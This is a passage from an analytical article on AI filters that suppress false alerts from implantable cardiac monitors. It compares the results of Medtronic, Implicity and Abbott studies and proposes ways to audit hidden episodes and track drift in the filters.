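The differences between sites are hard to interpret because about 7% of the patients, or roughly 31 people, sent more than 90% of all alerts. At a site with about 55 patients, two or three people with unusual ECGs could determine whether the filter hides 17% or 39% of alerts.

### Two percentages with different denominators

The gap between 28.6% in Scotland and roughly 80 to 90% in Medtronic's tests looks like a failure, but the two figures answer different questions. Medtronic divided the false alerts removed by all false alerts of the same type. The Scottish figure divides all hidden alerts by all alerts, including true ones, other rhythms and episodes that the bypass rules protect. If few of the hidden alerts are true,

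share hidden ≈ share of all alerts that are removable × share of those removed,

where a removable alert is a false alert for atrial fibrillation or a pause that no bypass rule protects.

The filter hid 887 atrial fibrillation alerts and 120 pause alerts in Scotland. If it removed 89.5% of removable atrial fibrillation alerts and 78.4% of removable pause alerts, as Medtronic reports for the Reveal LINQ, there were about 887/0.895 = 991 and 120/0.784 = 153 removable alerts of each type, together a third of all alerts. If it removed only half of the removable alerts, there were 2,014 of them, or 57% of all alerts, and both shares are plausible.

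Experts could tell these cases apart by reading 200 randomly chosen alerts from the 2,509 that staff saw. If Medtronic's figures hold, about 11 of the 200 would be alerts that the filter should have removed. If the filter removed only half of such alerts, the sample would contain about 80. The paper does not report this breakdown.

### Results for other clinics and other filters

Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 US patients who had a LINQ II with AccuRhythm and 13,211 who had other monitors, at 140 clinics. They counted an alert as "non-actionable" if technicians at Octagos Health, a monitoring company, dismissed it without sending it to a clinician. A clinic with 600 patients would have 2,110 non-actionable alerts a year with AccuRhythm and 5,078 without it, a difference of 58.5%.

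This comparison uses another denominator, because non-actionable alerts include true but repetitive episodes in patients whose doctors already knew about the arrhythmia. Every patient in the AccuRhythm group had a LINQ II and nobody in the other group did, so some of the difference may come from better detection in the implant rather than from the filter. The difference from Medtronic's other monitors was about 50%. The analysis did not adjust for the patients' age or diagnosis. Medtronic paid the open-access fee.

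In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2024) tested a filter from the French company Implicity. The filter combines a neural network with hand-designed measurements and takes the monitor's programmed limits into account. It labels an episode normal only if it finds no abnormality anywhere in the recording. An expert committee adjudicated 879 episodes.

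The filter removed 215 of 283 false positives (76.0%) and kept 509 of 516 true episodes (98.6%). It labelled 229 of all 879 episodes normal (26%), a lower percentage because it is a share of all episodes, not just false positives. In a separate sample that better resembled a clinic's workload, the filter would have removed 33% of all episodes. The paper concludes that the filter removes "nearly 100%" of false positives, which contradicts its own result of 76%.

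The experts disagreed about all seven missed episodes, and none was a pause, a slow rhythm or a ventricular tachycardia. This is reassuring for pauses, because the test included 90, but less so for ventricular tachycardia, because it included only ten. By the 3/n rule, the filter could still miss more than a quarter of ventricular tachycardias. All the monitors were Medtronic models, and several authors work for Implicity. Implicity's recent claim of "up to 76%" fewer false positives, for a product that covers four makers, may be based on this study. If so, the figure would not measure the product's performance on the other three makers' monitors, or on alerts that a maker's own filter has already screened.

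Abbott's prospective study is the only one of these with an independent reference. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues, 2025), patients with an Assert-IQ monitor also wore an external recorder for an average of six days, and a laboratory labelled the recordings blind. Of the 135 patients with usable recordings, 39 had atrial fibrillation during that time.

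Abbott's network kept all 1,004 true detections and removed 183 of 252 false ones (72.6%), compared with the 81% Abbott reports for its own labelled set. It removed 81.4% of false detections caused by irregular sinus rhythm, 74.0% of those caused by noise or oversensing, and 62.9% of those caused by early beats.

The benefit looks smaller when measured by patient. Before filtering, 16 of the 96 patients without atrial fibrillation had at least one false detection. The network removed all false detections for five of these patients, but the other 11 still appeared to have the condition. The perfect sensitivity comes from only 39 people, all with known atrial fibrillation, so the share of such patients with a missed episode could be as high as 8%. Five authors work for Abbott.

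Comparison with the external recorder also showed that the implanted monitor detected 99.4% of the episodes but only 93.0% of the total time in atrial fibrillation. A review of stored episodes could not have measured what the monitor missed, because that signal never reached the server.

### Why misses stay out of sight

Neither the Scottish nor the US study reports checking the hidden episodes. The Scottish paper lists its 1,007 hidden alerts as "false AF" and "false pause", but the network itself assigned those labels. The same problem affects *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis*, which used Medtronic's networks in place of experts to judge the episodes of 12,020 patients and found no arrhythmia in about 40% of them. The paper notes that the networks' false positives would make arrhythmias look slightly too common. Any true episodes that the networks rejected would have the opposite effect,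 and the study could not count them.

A clinic that sees only the alerts that pass the filter can mistake a failing filter for an improving one. Suppose 1,000 episodes arrive, 200 of them true, and the filter removes 85% of the 800 false ones. With a sensitivity of 99%, the filter wrongly removes 2 true episodes, and staff see 198 true and 120 false ones. If the sensitivity drops to 80%, it wrongly removes 40, and staff see 160 true and 120 false ones. They then have 12% fewer alerts to review, and the share that are true falls only from 62% to 57%, which they could easily attribute to a change in the patients.

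Staff discover that a device has missed an abnormal rhythm only if another source reveals it, such as a second recorder or the patient's collapse. Reuters found at least 16 incident reports in which Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors had allegedly failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. It declined to explain every case in full.

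Medtronic may well be right about the 16, but an outsider can't check its review. The reports also cover only the cases that someone noticed, so they can't show whether there was one miss or thousands.

### Auditing the hidden episodes

Auditors have to read episodes that the filter has hidden, so the server must keep them, as Implicity's platform does. Innolitics, which republishes FDA summaries, says Abbott's server removes episodes classified as false and does not display them. Before buying, a clinic should find out whether it can retrieve such episodes, and for how long.

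The check that takes the least work is to test the filter on past alerts before activating it. Staff in Scotland received 4,261 alerts in the year before the filter was activated. If they recorded a diagnosis for each, Medtronic could have run its filter on those alerts and compared the results with the diagnoses. That would have measured both the false alerts removed and the true ones lost in these patients, with almost no extra reading.

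After activation, the audit needs a random sample. If experts had read 300 of Scotland's 1,007 hidden alerts and found no true ones, they could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, that the filter had hidden nine or more. To turn this into a sensitivity, they would also need the number of true episodes that staff saw:

sensitivity = true episodes shown / (true episodes shown + true episodes hidden).

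If a classifier hid eight true alerts, its sensitivity would be 99% if it showed 800 true alerts and 93% if it showed 100. Experts therefore have to label a sample of the visible alerts, as well as the hidden ones, to estimate how many are true.

Having experts review 300 hidden episodes per device model each quarter is workable. Suppose 0.3% of hidden episodes are true when the filter works as intended, and the maker investigates if the experts find four or more true episodes in a quarter.

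| True share of hidden episodes | Expected in 300 | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 3 | 35% | 82% |
| 2% | 6 | 85% | Over 99% |

These chances assume that episodes are independent. The maker should run an extra audit soon after any change to the network or to a monitor's firmware, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

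Results for one device model can't be assumed to apply to another, since the pause figures differed between models (97.4% and 78.4%). A pooled sample doesn't solve this, because it may include too few alerts from some models. If the Scottish service drew 300 hidden alerts from all its patients, probably only a handful would come from the seven people with a LINQ II. Each model also needs separate results for atrial fibrillation and pauses.

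If hidden alerts are as concentrated in a few patients as alerts in general, about 270 of 300 drawn at random would come from roughly 31 people. The auditor should instead draw one hidden episode per patient, as van Krimpen and colleagues did. To estimate the share of all hidden episodes that are true, the auditor must then weight each patient by their number of hidden episodes.

The auditor should mix episodes the filter rejected with ones it kept, so that readers can't tell which are which. A second reader should check every apparent miss, because a reader who mistakes 1% of false episodes for true ones would report about three misses in 300 rejected episodes by error alone, compared with an expected 0.9 real ones.

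A single service can't do these audits alone. Four audits of 300 hidden alerts each would require 1,200, more than the Scottish sites had in total. Reading them would take 220 to 260 hours at the 11 to 13 minutes per alert that Alexander and colleagues assume, which is more than the 185 to 218 hours they estimate the filter saved. The maker, or a group of hospitals, should run the quarterly audit across many clinics and publish the results for each model.

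The Scottish sites could still have read all 120 hidden pauses in 22 to 26 hours. This would have been worthwhile, since nearly all their patients had a monitor because of fainting, and a single pause can lead to a pacemaker. If a reader confirms a miss, the service should read every hidden episode from that patient, because the same unusual ECG may have caused the filter to err repeatedly.

Random re-reading of transmissions already happens on a large scale. Katapadi and colleagues report that an independent specialist reviews up to 15% of those that Octagos Health handles. But Octagos apparently receives them after Medtronic's filter has run, so the specialist would not see what was filtered out.

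### Tracking drift between audits

Between audits, the maker can track statistics that give an earlier but less certain warning of distribution shift, and should keep them separately for each device model and firmware version.

| Statistic | Needs expert labels? | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of atrial fibrillation alerts hidden, and of pauses | No | New firmware, a new network version or different patients |
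| Share of alerts shown because of a bypass rule | No | Reprogramming, or more patients marking symptoms |
| Distribution of the network's scores | No | Signals unlike the training data |
| R-wave height and share of noisy signal | No | Loose monitors, or a change in the implant procedure |
| Share of patients disconnected | No | Fewer alerts because data are not arriving |
| True share of visible alerts | Yes, from routine reading | More false alerts getting through, or fewer true events |
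| True share of hidden alerts | Yes, from the audit | Lost episodes |

R-wave height is especially important in monitors that report pauses. DAIC (2026), a cardiology trade magazine, describes an analysis in which 46.8% of pause episodes were false because the monitor had failed to sense R waves. If a new implant technique made R waves smaller, false pauses would increase before anyone had labelled an episode.

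A common way to compare score distributions is the population stability index. The maker sorts scores into groups and calculates

Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before).

Suppose 50% of episodes used to score below 0.2, 10% between 0.2 and 0.8, and 40% above 0.8, and the shares are now 40%, 20% and 40%. The population stability index is 0.02 + 0.07 + 0 = 0.09. This counts as stable under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, which sets the limit at 0.1, even though the share of doubtful episodes in the middle group has doubled. The maker should therefore set its own limit from past variation and track the middle group separately.

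One patient can also distort these figures. Scotland had about 293 potential alerts a month, and the filter hid about 84 of them. If one person's monitor came loose and sent another 100 false alerts, all of which the filter hid, the share hidden would jump from 29% to 47% even though the filter was working well. Counting at most five alerts per patient each month prevents this, and staff can use a separate list of the patients with the most alerts to see whose monitor needs attention.

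When a statistic changes, the maker can run a fixed set of old episodes through the current system. A locked network should produce exactly the same outputs as before, so any difference means something in the software has changed. If the outputs match, the cause lies in the incoming signals, the patients or the clinics' settings, and the next audit sample should come from the affected device model.

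While investigating, the maker can label that model's doubtful episodes instead of hiding them. Katapadi and colleagues report that Biotronik's SmartECG already does this, marking episodes it classifies as false but leaving them visible. Staff then have more to read, but they can still find an episode the network got wrong.
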